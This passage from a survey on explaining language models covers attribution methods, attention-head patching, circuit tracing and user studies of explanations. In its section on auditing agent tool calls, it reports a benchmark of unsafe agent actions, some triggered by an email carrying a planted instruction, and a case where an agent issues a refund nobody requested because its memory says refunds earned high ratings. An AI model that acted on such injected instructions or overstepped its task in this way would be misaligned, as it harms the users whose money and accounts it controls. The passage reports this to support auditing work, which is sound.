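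An ordinary gradient can't divide such a large change exactly, so DeltaTrace uses the values from both runs. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 between the altered prompt and the original, and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace attributes 0.6 of this increase to the value (its change of 2, multiplied by the average weight of 0.3) and 0.4 to the weight (its change of 0.2, multiplied by the average value of 2). The two parts add up to exactly 1.0, the full increase. Similar rules cover linear attention, so the method also works on models that have no complete attention map.

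The results show how hard it is to explain an answer that draws on many facts. Liang and colleagues hid sentences containing keys and their values among distractors and asked Qwen3-8B for two, four or eight of the values. They then measured how much of the relevant sentences appeared among the 10% of tokens with the highest scores:

| Keys requested | Altering parts of the prompt | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
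|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 21% | 46% | 67% |
| 4 | 9% | 20% | 40% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 8% | 8% | 14% |

FlashTrace, an earlier method from 2026, follows importance back through the response in several rounds. DeltaTrace did best in every row, but even its map would leave out most of the evidence with eight keys. The 10% limit may account for part of the decline, since eight sentences take up more space than two. DeltaTrace needed about 11 seconds in total for 16 examples, so speed was not an obstacle.

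### Tool calls

When an agent sends an email or issues a refund, the output to explain is an action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action can contain several decisions with different origins. If an agent transfers money, it may have chosen the transfer tool because of the user's request but taken the account number from an email. Scoring the whole call would mix the two. The paper proposes that the auditor first ask a specific question, such as where the account number came from. With a log-probability target, including only the digits of the account number in T does something similar.

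Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, search an agent's history in two stages to explain one of its actions. They first show the model the history one step at a time and record how much each new step raises the log-probability of the action. They then score each sentence in the steps that raise it most, both by the effect of deleting the sentence and by how well the sentence supports the action on its own. In one scenario, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund nobody requested. The method traced the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings.

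The first stage depends on the order of events, so if two emails contain the same account number, the first will get most of the credit. A step in which the agent writes "I will now issue the refund" may also score highly, although the agent is only announcing a decision that has an earlier cause.

In Qian and colleagues' test, the top-scoring sentence was 94% likely to be one that people had marked as a cause, compared with 81% for both ContextCite and leave-one-out. But the test used only eight histories, which the researchers had constructed themselves. The percentages fit 15 and 13 correct out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. The correct answers were sentences that all five annotators thought most likely to have contributed, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Computing gradient scores ran out of memory on the long cases.

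*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test set of more than 1,300 agent histories, including completed tasks, unsafe actions and refusals. A tool call and its result count as one step. Each history has one labelled main cause, and some unsafe actions also have a chain of contributing steps, such as an email with a planted instruction followed by the agent's search for the data requested in it. The paper's two baseline methods, leave-one-out and step-by-step gains, performed very differently across settings. People working with a language model assigned the labels, so these too record a judgement about the cause rather than a measured effect.

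### Tests on larger models

Most of the evidence on long answers comes from small open models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on models with at most 8 billion parameters, including one reasoning model. Liang and colleagues used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues used models with up to 14 billion. Limited tests of ContextCite, and of the method from Qian and colleagues, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than these and write much longer reasoning.

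Memory limits also restrict which answers researchers can study. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) covers reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, but for the last two it leaves out reasoning that exhausted the available memory or did not improve on answering directly. Its results for those two models therefore may not apply to the longest reasoning, or to reasoning that didn't help.

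Closed models often don't return the probability of a text the user supplies, so F can't be calculated for them. A user can still delete a passage, request several new answers, and count how many contain the disputed claim. This takes more runs, but it also shows whether the model would have made the same claim in other words.

The test of written reasoning in Basu and Chakraborty's *ICE* is a rare exception to the focus on small models. It covered ten models, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4, through their APIs. The reasoning steps being tested beat random steps 56% of the time for Gemini 3 on school mathematics and 51% of the time for Grok 4 on medical questions, both little better than chance.

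## Intervening on attention inside the model

Deleting a sentence from a prompt shows whether it affected the output, but not which part of the model used it. One attention head may give the sentence a large attention weight even though the output depends on other heads. To find out what a head contributes, researchers keep the text the same and change the head.

The simplest way to intervene on an attention head is to set its output to zero. A gentler way is to replace the output with the head's average output over many texts, which removes what the head computed about this text but keeps its usual background signal. Researchers can also insert the output that the same head produced on a different text. This is an example of activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines as overwriting some of a model's internal values with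 values saved from a run on another input.

### Patching one head

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives an example. The clean prompt, "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", pairs words with their opposites, so the right continuation is "Dirty". The corrupted prompt, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", has the same format and the same last word, but its examples no longer show opposites.

The researcher runs the model on clean prompts and saves the average output of one head. The model then processes the corrupted prompt twice, once normally and once with the saved output in place of that head's own. The head's effect is the difference:

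$$\text{effect}_h=p(\text{Dirty}\mid\text{corrupted prompt, head } h \text{ patched})-p(\text{Dirty}\mid\text{corrupted prompt})$$

If the probability of "Dirty" were 0.04 without the patch and 0.24 with it, the effect would be 0.20. The head's output would then carry information about opposites that the corrupted prompt lacks. Repeating the patch for every head shows where in the model that information travels.

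The result needs controls, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One patches the same heads with outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains other words, and the other patches an equal number of random heads. The original patch has to have a larger effect than either control. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters because it essentially defines the task, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out. If the corrupted prompt had kept the opposites and changed "Clean" to "Tall", the same procedure would have found heads that carry the last word.

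### Induction heads

The best-studied heads, called induction heads, complete repeated text. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model will probably continue with "Sally". An induction head helps by attending from the second "Aunt" to the token that followed the first one, and raising that token's logit. More generally, if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A.

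Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) why this takes two heads in different layers. An attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and at first the vector at "Sally" contains nothing about the word before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about "Aunt" into the vector at "Sally". The induction head's query at the second "Aunt" then matches the key at "Sally", and the value at that position carries "Sally" to the output. An attention map of the induction head would shade "Sally" and leave the first "Aunt" blank, although the match depends on that first "Aunt".

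Olsson and colleagues tested this account by changing their models so that each key blended the current token with the previous one. This made the previous-token head unnecessary, and single-layer models gained an ability they otherwise lacked. In small models without feed-forward networks, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit the models normally get from a longer context. Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on their largest models and relied mainly on correlations for those.

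Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran such experiments on Llama-3-8B. To find the induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much weight each head gave to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. About 3% of the heads averaged 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. Crosbie and Shutova then replaced the outputs of the top 1% of heads, about ten of the model's 1,024, with their average outputs over unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

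They also ran a more precise test, in which they left the heads working but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. This removed only the weights that an attention map of an induction head would highlight. The table shows percentage accuracy on tasks where the model saw ten labelled examples and guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Intact model | Induction heads replaced | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random heads replaced |
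|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do four letters repeat a pair, as in X H X H? | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Does one letter repeat at the end, as in V D D D? | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Is the sequence symmetrical, as in X B V B X? | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Is it a fruit followed by an animal? | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |

On the first task, blocking the pattern alone did more than four-fifths as much damage as replacing the whole heads. For these heads and tasks, the weights on those positions accounted for much of the model's performance. Shuffling had refuted the same claim for many of the recurrent classifiers. Accuracy on the fruit-and-animal task barely fell until Crosbie and Shutova replaced 3% of the heads, which reduced it to 69.4%. Blocking only the pattern in those heads left it at 82.2%, so the heads were probably contributing something else too.

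These tasks ask a model to classify patterns. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested literal repetition in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They showed models 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probability fell from 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. It stayed very low in Llama 3.1 8B, which had shown little tendency to repeat in the first place.

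Removing 100 random heads instead raised the probability in seven of the eight models. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some other heads normally counteract repetition. An attention map can't show this, because a large weight looks the same whether the head promotes a word or suppresses it.

It is less clear how much a model's use of examples depends on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task, reduced performance on tasks taught by examples more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads did more harm to a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that disabling the top induction head in eight small models impaired copying, but that disabling the feed-forward network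 in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect.

### Heads that retrieve facts from long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that fetch a fact from a long document. They hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in a particular park. A head scored a point for each token of the hidden sentence that received the head's highest attention weight as the model wrote that token. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored on at least a tenth of the sentence's tokens.

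When Wu and colleagues disabled about 50 of the top retrieval heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads lowered scores much less. With the retrieval heads disabled, a model still wrote fluently but made up an answer, such as going to the beach. Models sometimes made up answers even with all heads intact, and in those cases the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink. A developer could treat this pattern as a sign that an answer did not come from the document.

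This method finds heads that copy, and many answers don't appear word for word in the text. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. They score a head by how much it adds to the logit of the answer y from each position j:

$$\phi_j=\alpha_j\;u_y^{\top}W_O\,v_j$$

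Here α is the attention weight, v is the value, W_O is the head's output matrix, and u_y is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of y. In their illustration, a head with a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3. The method refines Kobayashi and colleagues' weighting by value length by also accounting for whether the vector points towards the answer.

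On questions of this kind, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct answers. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest contributions reduced the score to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads selected by Wu and colleagues' criterion reduced it to 0.292. Disabling random heads made little difference. Without the 50 highest-contributing heads, the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from its training, so it does not need those heads for everything.

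Part of the gap comes from how the heads were selected. When Gema and colleagues kept their own procedure but selected heads using only the attention weights, the score after disabling 50 heads was 0.148. In the largest Gemma model they tested, disabling the top 20 or 50 heads did more damage when the heads were selected by weights alone than when they were selected by contributions.

Retrieval heads also matter for documents that contain images. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) disabled the top retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and its score on questions about long documents fell from 48.2% to 5.7%. Disabling random heads lowered the score to 32.2%. To select the heads, they measured how much attention each head gave to the evidence when the model was asked the real question, then subtracted the amount it gave when the question was just "N/A". The same subtraction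 can remove attention unrelated to the question from an attention map.

### What circuit tracing leaves out

Disabling heads shows where a model performs a task, but not how. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to reconstruct the steps. The method replaces the model's feed-forward networks with a trained substitute made of features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. It then graphs how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

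The method holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run so that these contributions add up. A head's output is then a weighted sum, which the graph can divide among its sources. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why the head attended to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this makes their graphs "essentially useless". For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku links the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but leaves out the match with "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but not to anything that distinguishes 1945 from the other years.

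Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the weights. If the query and the key behind an attention score are both sums of features, one can multiply out their product:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,g_j+\text{remainder}$$

The features f, with strengths a, are at the attending position, and the features g, with strengths b, are at the position it might attend to. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The method also records how much each head contributed to each link in the graph.

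For the second "Aunt", the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their keys. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. In another experiment, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in the queries of certain heads redirected their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

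The method explains the score at each position separately, but softmax computes each attention weight from the scores at all positions. A head may attend to one word mainly because all the others scored even lower, and detecting this still takes manual inspection. Some of the score also stays in the remainder, which has no readable meaning.

According to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026), researchers can often explain a particular weight but have no reliable way to split a whole attention layer into parts that each do one thing. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to find interpretable components in queries and keys, including some for categories of meaning.

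In one of Luger and colleagues' examples, a head attended to a word because its position held information from elsewhere in the text, which an attention map would not show. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and while processing "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head tends to link a place with one that doesn't belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

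### Compensation between heads

A head can matter even if removing it doesn't change the output. Suppose head A supplies an applicant's income, and head B in a later layer supplies it only when A has not. Disabling either head alone leaves the answer the same because the other head supplies the income.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. When researchers disabled heads in later layers, the model partly compensated for many of them.

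Researchers can reduce the problem by holding the other heads' attention fixed during the experiment. When Kamath and colleagues did this with the Aunt Sally prompt, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Researchers can also disable heads in groups. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) disabled a group of closely connected heads in GPT-2 small, including all five known induction heads, which eliminated 94.7% of the model's copying. But disabling a group reveals little about any one head in it. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by patching, and in Qwen3-8B only two of the top ten were also in the top ten of their main ranking.

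### Unusual states and narrow tests

Disabling many heads can also break a model in ways unrelated to the task. In Li and colleagues' document test, disabling random heads lowered the model's score by 16 points. When they disabled 10% of the heads instead of 5%, the model often repeated a phrase until it reached the length limit. A drop in accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the drop from disabling random heads, preferably in the same layers.

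Gema and colleagues use average values because these keep later layers closer to their normal state, but an average over many texts may be a value that no single text produces. A patch from another text is at least a real output of that head. However, the rest of the model is processing a different text, so the combination can still be unlike anything from training, just as an input with words deleted can be.

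Even a clear result may apply only to the prompts tested. Luger and colleagues found that a head earlier work had linked to counting the characters in a line also joins the parts of split words and the two halves of a year such as 1776. Its attention to years is strong only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that no individual example had revealed. They conclude that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what one would expect from a narrow task.

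Retrieval heads seem to generalize better. Li and colleagues identified the top text-retrieval heads in documents of 8,000 tokens, and disabling those heads reduced accuracy on text questions in documents of 128,000 tokens to 9.1%, even though only 71% of them were also among the top heads at that length.

### Using a map that has passed a test

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and a map of its retrieval heads highlights a line about missed payments. A developer who has selected these heads using other loan applications can block their attention to that line without changing anything else. When Li and colleagues ran a similar test, blocking only the path from the evidence to the question and the answer, retrieval became much worse. For comparison, the developer should also block the same heads' attention to another line of equal length, and random heads' attention to the line about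 missed payments.

If the probability of a refusal falls much further in the main test than in either comparison, the map supports the causal claim that information these heads took from that line contributed to the refusal. The information may still have originated elsewhere, as in the Zambian example. If the probability doesn't change, the map is neither confirmed nor refuted, because other heads may have compensated.

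Someone who only wants to know whether the missed payments mattered can delete the line and run the model again, which is easier and doesn't require access to the model's internal values. Testing heads is more useful to a developer who wants to know how the information reached the answer, or who wants to test a set of heads once and then read their maps for thousands of applications. The same heads will often remain useful after the model is trained further. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of base models and their later versions. Correlations between model families were below 0.1, so a bank that switches to a different family has to find and test the heads again.

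## Testing whether the explanation helps the people who use it

A map can describe a model accurately and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose the bank's developer has confirmed that a line about missed payments contributed to a refusal. A loan officer who sees the line shaded might notice that the payments were eventually made and overrule the model, or might become more confident that the model is right. The only way to find out is to give loan officers the map and see what they decide. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that only about 20% of projects that evaluate explanations involve human subjects.

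DARPA's programme was an exception because it expected each development team to run experiments with users. The Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a common template for these experiments, and the same template works for testing an attention map.

### The four conditions

Gunning and Aha list four conditions under which people perform the same task. In the first, they use the explainable system but see no explanations. In the second, the system explains every recommendation, decision or action. In the third, it gives only partial explanations, with some features removed. In the fourth, people use the best available non-explainable system.

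The first two conditions use the same underlying system, so any difference between their results is the effect of the explanation. Partial explanations help to show which features produce that effect. The ordinary system is included because builders may have sacrificed accuracy to make their system explainable. Users might then do better with explanations than without them, but worse than with a more accurate system.

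Displaying a model's attention weights doesn't change its answers, so the first and fourth conditions are the same for an attention map. One of those two groups could instead see the same number of words shaded at random. If this group does as well as the group with the real map, any benefit came from the shading itself, perhaps because it made people read more slowly. Word-removal tests include a random baseline for the same reason.

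Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend also measuring how well the person and the machine each do alone. In an experiment they describe, people identified a tree's species from a picture of one leaf. People who saw the model's answer did about as well as the model alone, which Davis and colleagues take as a sign that these people trusted the model too much. People who also saw an explanation did better than both the model alone and the people who saw only its answer. If the model alone had done best, it might have made sense to automate the task, however much the explanation helped people.

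The programme's psychology team similarly wrote in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) that researchers need to evaluate the person and the machine as one working system, not just how each performs alone.

### What to measure

Gunning and Aha give five measures of how effective an explanation is. The last column of the table shows how a bank might apply each to an attention map for a loan decision.

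| Measure | What it records | Possible test with loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance | A specialist checks that the map states its layer, head and output token |
| Satisfaction | The user's rating of its completeness, usefulness and accuracy | A questionnaire |
| Mental model | The user's understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do in new situations | Officers predict the model's decisions on new applications |
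| Task performance | Success at the task the system supports | The share of correct loan decisions, and the time taken |
| Appropriate reliance | Knowing when to trust the system and when not to | How often officers follow correct recommendations and overrule wrong ones |

In the psychology team's account, an explanation improves the user's mental model, a better mental model improves performance, and appropriate reliance follows. Any of these steps can fail. Turek reports that in the study of collapsed lungs by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than the patient's condition. They had a fairly good mental model of the algorithm, but that did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

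To study users' mental models of an AI, Mueller and colleagues suggest asking users to predict its decisions and interviewing them afterwards. They also warn that experimental procedures tacitly make participants work out explanations for themselves. People who have to predict an AI's decisions will probably study it harder than they would in their ordinary work, so the results may be better than the bank can expect from its staff.

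Describing reliance takes at least two numbers. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) uses justified positive trust, the percentage of the model's correct predictions that a person expected to be correct, and justified negative trust, the percentage of its wrong predictions that the person expected to be wrong. Someone who always expects the model to be right scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who guesses by tossing a coin scores about 50% on both. The two scores add up to about 100% in each case, and neither person can tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

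### Why satisfaction misleads

Users can't easily judge how much an explanation has helped them, because they often don't find out which of their decisions were wrong. They do know whether it was clear and made sense, so their ratings mostly measure plausibility. The doctors who tested Carvallo and colleagues' browser extension gave its highlights middling ratings, but those ratings don't show whether the highlights helped anyone classify studies correctly.

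Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations. Explanations generally made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on trust and on objective understanding, such as the ability to predict the model's output.

Asking people how much they trust a system is no better than asking whether they are satisfied. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants expected the system to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. An explanation that raised their trust further would have done harm. Davis and colleagues think researchers should measure usefulness instead, and trust only in long studies of real use, where people can learn whether a system deserves it. DARPA's measure of appropriate reliance avoids part of this objection because it counts trust in a wrong answer as a failure.

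A high satisfaction rating is not evidence that an explanation works, but satisfaction is still worth measuring because people may ignore an explanation they dislike.

### Saliency maps in a strategy game

The Oregon State University team compared a saliency map with another kind of explanation. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 124 people with no training in AI watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank and repeatedly chose which of four areas of the game map to attack.

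One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps of the parts of the game that the agent focused on. A third saw bars that broke down the rewards the agent expected from each possible action, and the last group saw both the maps and the bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw the choice and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how they thought the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure participants' mental models.

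Only the group that saw both the saliency map and the reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. The bars helped people predict the agent's next choice more than the map did. This is plausible because the bars compare the agent's options, while a saliency map shows which parts of its input the agent focused on. Like a saliency map, an attention map doesn't compare options.

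The predictions also varied greatly from one decision to the next in all four groups, so a researcher who had tested only two or three decisions could have reached almost any conclusion about which explanation was best. There was no evidence that any group improved over the session.

### After-action review

Dodge and colleagues suspected that the agent was hard to understand because it had no coherent model of the game. They built a new agent that played a version of StarCraft II and planned by searching a tree of possible future moves, and they showed users this tree. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 whose explanation left out future moves.

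But the participants had to invent a method for studying the agent as well as trying to understand it. The team therefore gave them one, adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s for discussing an exercise once it is over. A facilitator leads one or more assessors through seven steps:

1. The facilitator describes the domain.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
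3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a particular decision.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what they learned from the decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor writes down what they learned overall.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision. In the team's first study, participants did this at every third decision in a game with 22 decisions. They wrote down what they thought should happen in the next three rounds, watched those rounds, and then explained what had happened and why. The researchers wanted participants to commit to a prediction so that they would question the agent's choices instead of passively accepting them.

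The team then tested whether the procedure helped experienced players find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. All the players had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. The players who followed it reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real.

Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from how people used them. Part of it could have come from people spending more time or attention on each decision, which the review more or less forces them to do. The team did not test the effect of the predictions separately.

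The researchers sorted 750 remarks from participants by the kind of question they addressed. Of these, 107 were about why the agent did what it did, but only 5 were about why it did not do something else. None of the study's five review questions asked about this directly, so anyone who wants users to consider alternatives should probably add one that does.

A bank could adapt the procedure fairly easily. Before seeing the model's recommendation, the loan officer would read the application and write down a decision and the lines that matter most. The officer would then look at the recommendation and the map and explain any difference between the shaded lines and their own list. A difference gives the officer something specific to check, though it doesn't prove that either the map or the list is wrong. Doing this for every application would take too long, so the procedure is better suited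 to deciding whether to rely on the model at all.

### Heat maps against no explanation

Akula and Zhu's study gives the strongest evidence here against heat maps. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, which had one of the DARPA programme's teams. They randomly divided 180 people with no background in computer vision into nine groups. Every group saw photographs of birds and the species an image classifier had predicted for each. Eight groups also saw explanations, a different kind for each group. The researchers then tested how well people could tell which predictions would be right.

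Trust and reliance scores in the five groups that saw heat maps did not differ significantly from those in the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heat maps. One showed how much a concept such as stripes mattered to a prediction, and the other showed what would have to change in the picture for the classifier to choose a different species.

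Akula and Zhu use "attention" in their title and for all five heat maps they tested, but none of the maps showed attention weights. The maps came from class activation mapping, its gradient-weighted version, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many slightly altered copies of an image. They chose images partly because earlier work had found such maps reasonably faithful for image classifiers. The study is therefore evidence that heat maps can fail to help people even when they are faithful, but it applies to attention maps only by analogy.

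Participants also rated the explanations from 0 to 9:

| Explanation | Usefulness | Sufficiency | Confidence | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Gradient-weighted version | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| LIME | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Concepts | 7.4 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
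| Features present or absent | 6.1 | 5.95 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Changes that would alter the answer | 7.2 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Here the usefulness ratings agreed with the objective results, so satisfaction ratings aren't always misleading. But ratings of confidence and understandability did not differ significantly between the groups, so asking participants only whether they understood the explanation would have missed most of the difference.

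In a further test, people rated the reliability of three classifiers of different quality after seeing their predictions and explanations, only for images that all three had classified correctly. The heat maps were again no better than no explanation, but the other three kinds of explanation were better. This matters to anyone who hopes to choose between language models by looking at their attention maps.

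Akula and Zhu don't give figures for the main comparison. If the groups were equal in size, each had 20 people. Comparing two groups that small gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The study might have missed a modest benefit from heat maps. Still, none of the five heat maps showed a benefit, while two other explanations did in groups drawn from the same pool. Akula and Zhu also report that people's reliance improved less over several sessions with heat maps than with no explanation, but that experiment had only eight participants.

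### What the programme as a whole found

Roughly 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided around 1,900 of them in person or by video, and the other 10,800 worked through the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Turek's summary of the lessons gives no effect sizes and combines studies of very different systems, so it is best read as the programme's judgement of its own evidence.

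Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that didn't. But explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need the help. Someone who can see at once that a photograph shows a truck gains nothing from a heat map of the wheels. Similarly, highlighting words in a two-line film review probably won't help anyone judge it better, even though short reviews are often used to test saliency methods.

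Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable for unusual cases. This makes sense for the systems the programme studied. If a classifier's heat map covers the background instead of the bird, the user has a reason to doubt the answer, whereas an explanation of a correct answer can at best confirm it.

The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse. A loan officer who has to read a map with a thousand shaded words has less time for the application. Turek adds that measurements can change over time, so a result from a user's first hour with a system may not hold a month later.

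The Berkeley team found that people's trust in a self-driving car rose significantly more when they could also give it written rules as advice than when it only explained itself. Turek says such advice also improved safety. An attention map doesn't give people a comparable way to correct a model.

### Sharing a task with a machine

In most of the studies described so far, people looked at an AI's decision and accepted it, rejected it or predicted the next one. In human-machine teaming, a person and an AI system share a task, and the person has to read any explanation while working. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) examined this with participants who worked with a simulated robot in Minecraft, a building game. The study was outside the DARPA programme and was partly funded by the US Air Force.

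The robot chose its actions by following small decision trees that the researchers had written. It could display its current tree with the active branches highlighted, or just a short phrase about what it was doing. Both explanations were therefore faithful by construction, which is never true of an explanation of a large language model. Any difficulty people had with them could not be due to unfaithfulness.

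In the first experiment, 48 people watched three ten-minute episodes, one with each of the two explanations and one with no explanation. Every two minutes the researchers blanked the screen and asked questions. Neither explanation helped people perceive the current state of the game, which they could already see. Both helped them understand the robot's decisions, and the full tree also helped them predict what it would do next.

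In the second experiment, 30 other people built a house of 89 parts with the robot as quickly as they could. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the full tree did not make them significantly faster. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a good enough idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so the explanations only distracted them.

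The full tree gave people the best understanding when they were watching the robot, but it didn't help them when they were working with it. People still rated the robot with the full tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, and experts' ratings were similar to novices'. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen a display that didn't help novices and probably slowed experts.

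The groups were small, the participants were between 18 and 23 years old, and the researchers divided them into experts and novices only after looking at their building times. The results also concern speed, which matters less to a loan officer than to someone doing a timed building task. Still, they fit the programme's finding that explanations take effort, and suggest that a bank should test experienced officers separately from new ones.

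### Explanations in answers from language models

A language model usually explains its answers without being asked. If someone asks whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, the model will probably also give the dates. These details are reasons to believe the answer, but they may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affect people.

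Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. The participants became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself and looked for sources to check it. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's answers in advance from the output of ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. The researchers varied whether each answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Each participant saw answers of different kinds.

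Explanations made people more likely to rely on both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. With either an explanation or sources, people were more confident in their own answers, thought Theta had justified its answer better, and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Again, people's ratings didn't show which feature increased over-reliance and which reduced it.

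These effects can raise or lower the number of correct decisions, depending on how often the model is right. For questions with two possible answers, the share that people get right is

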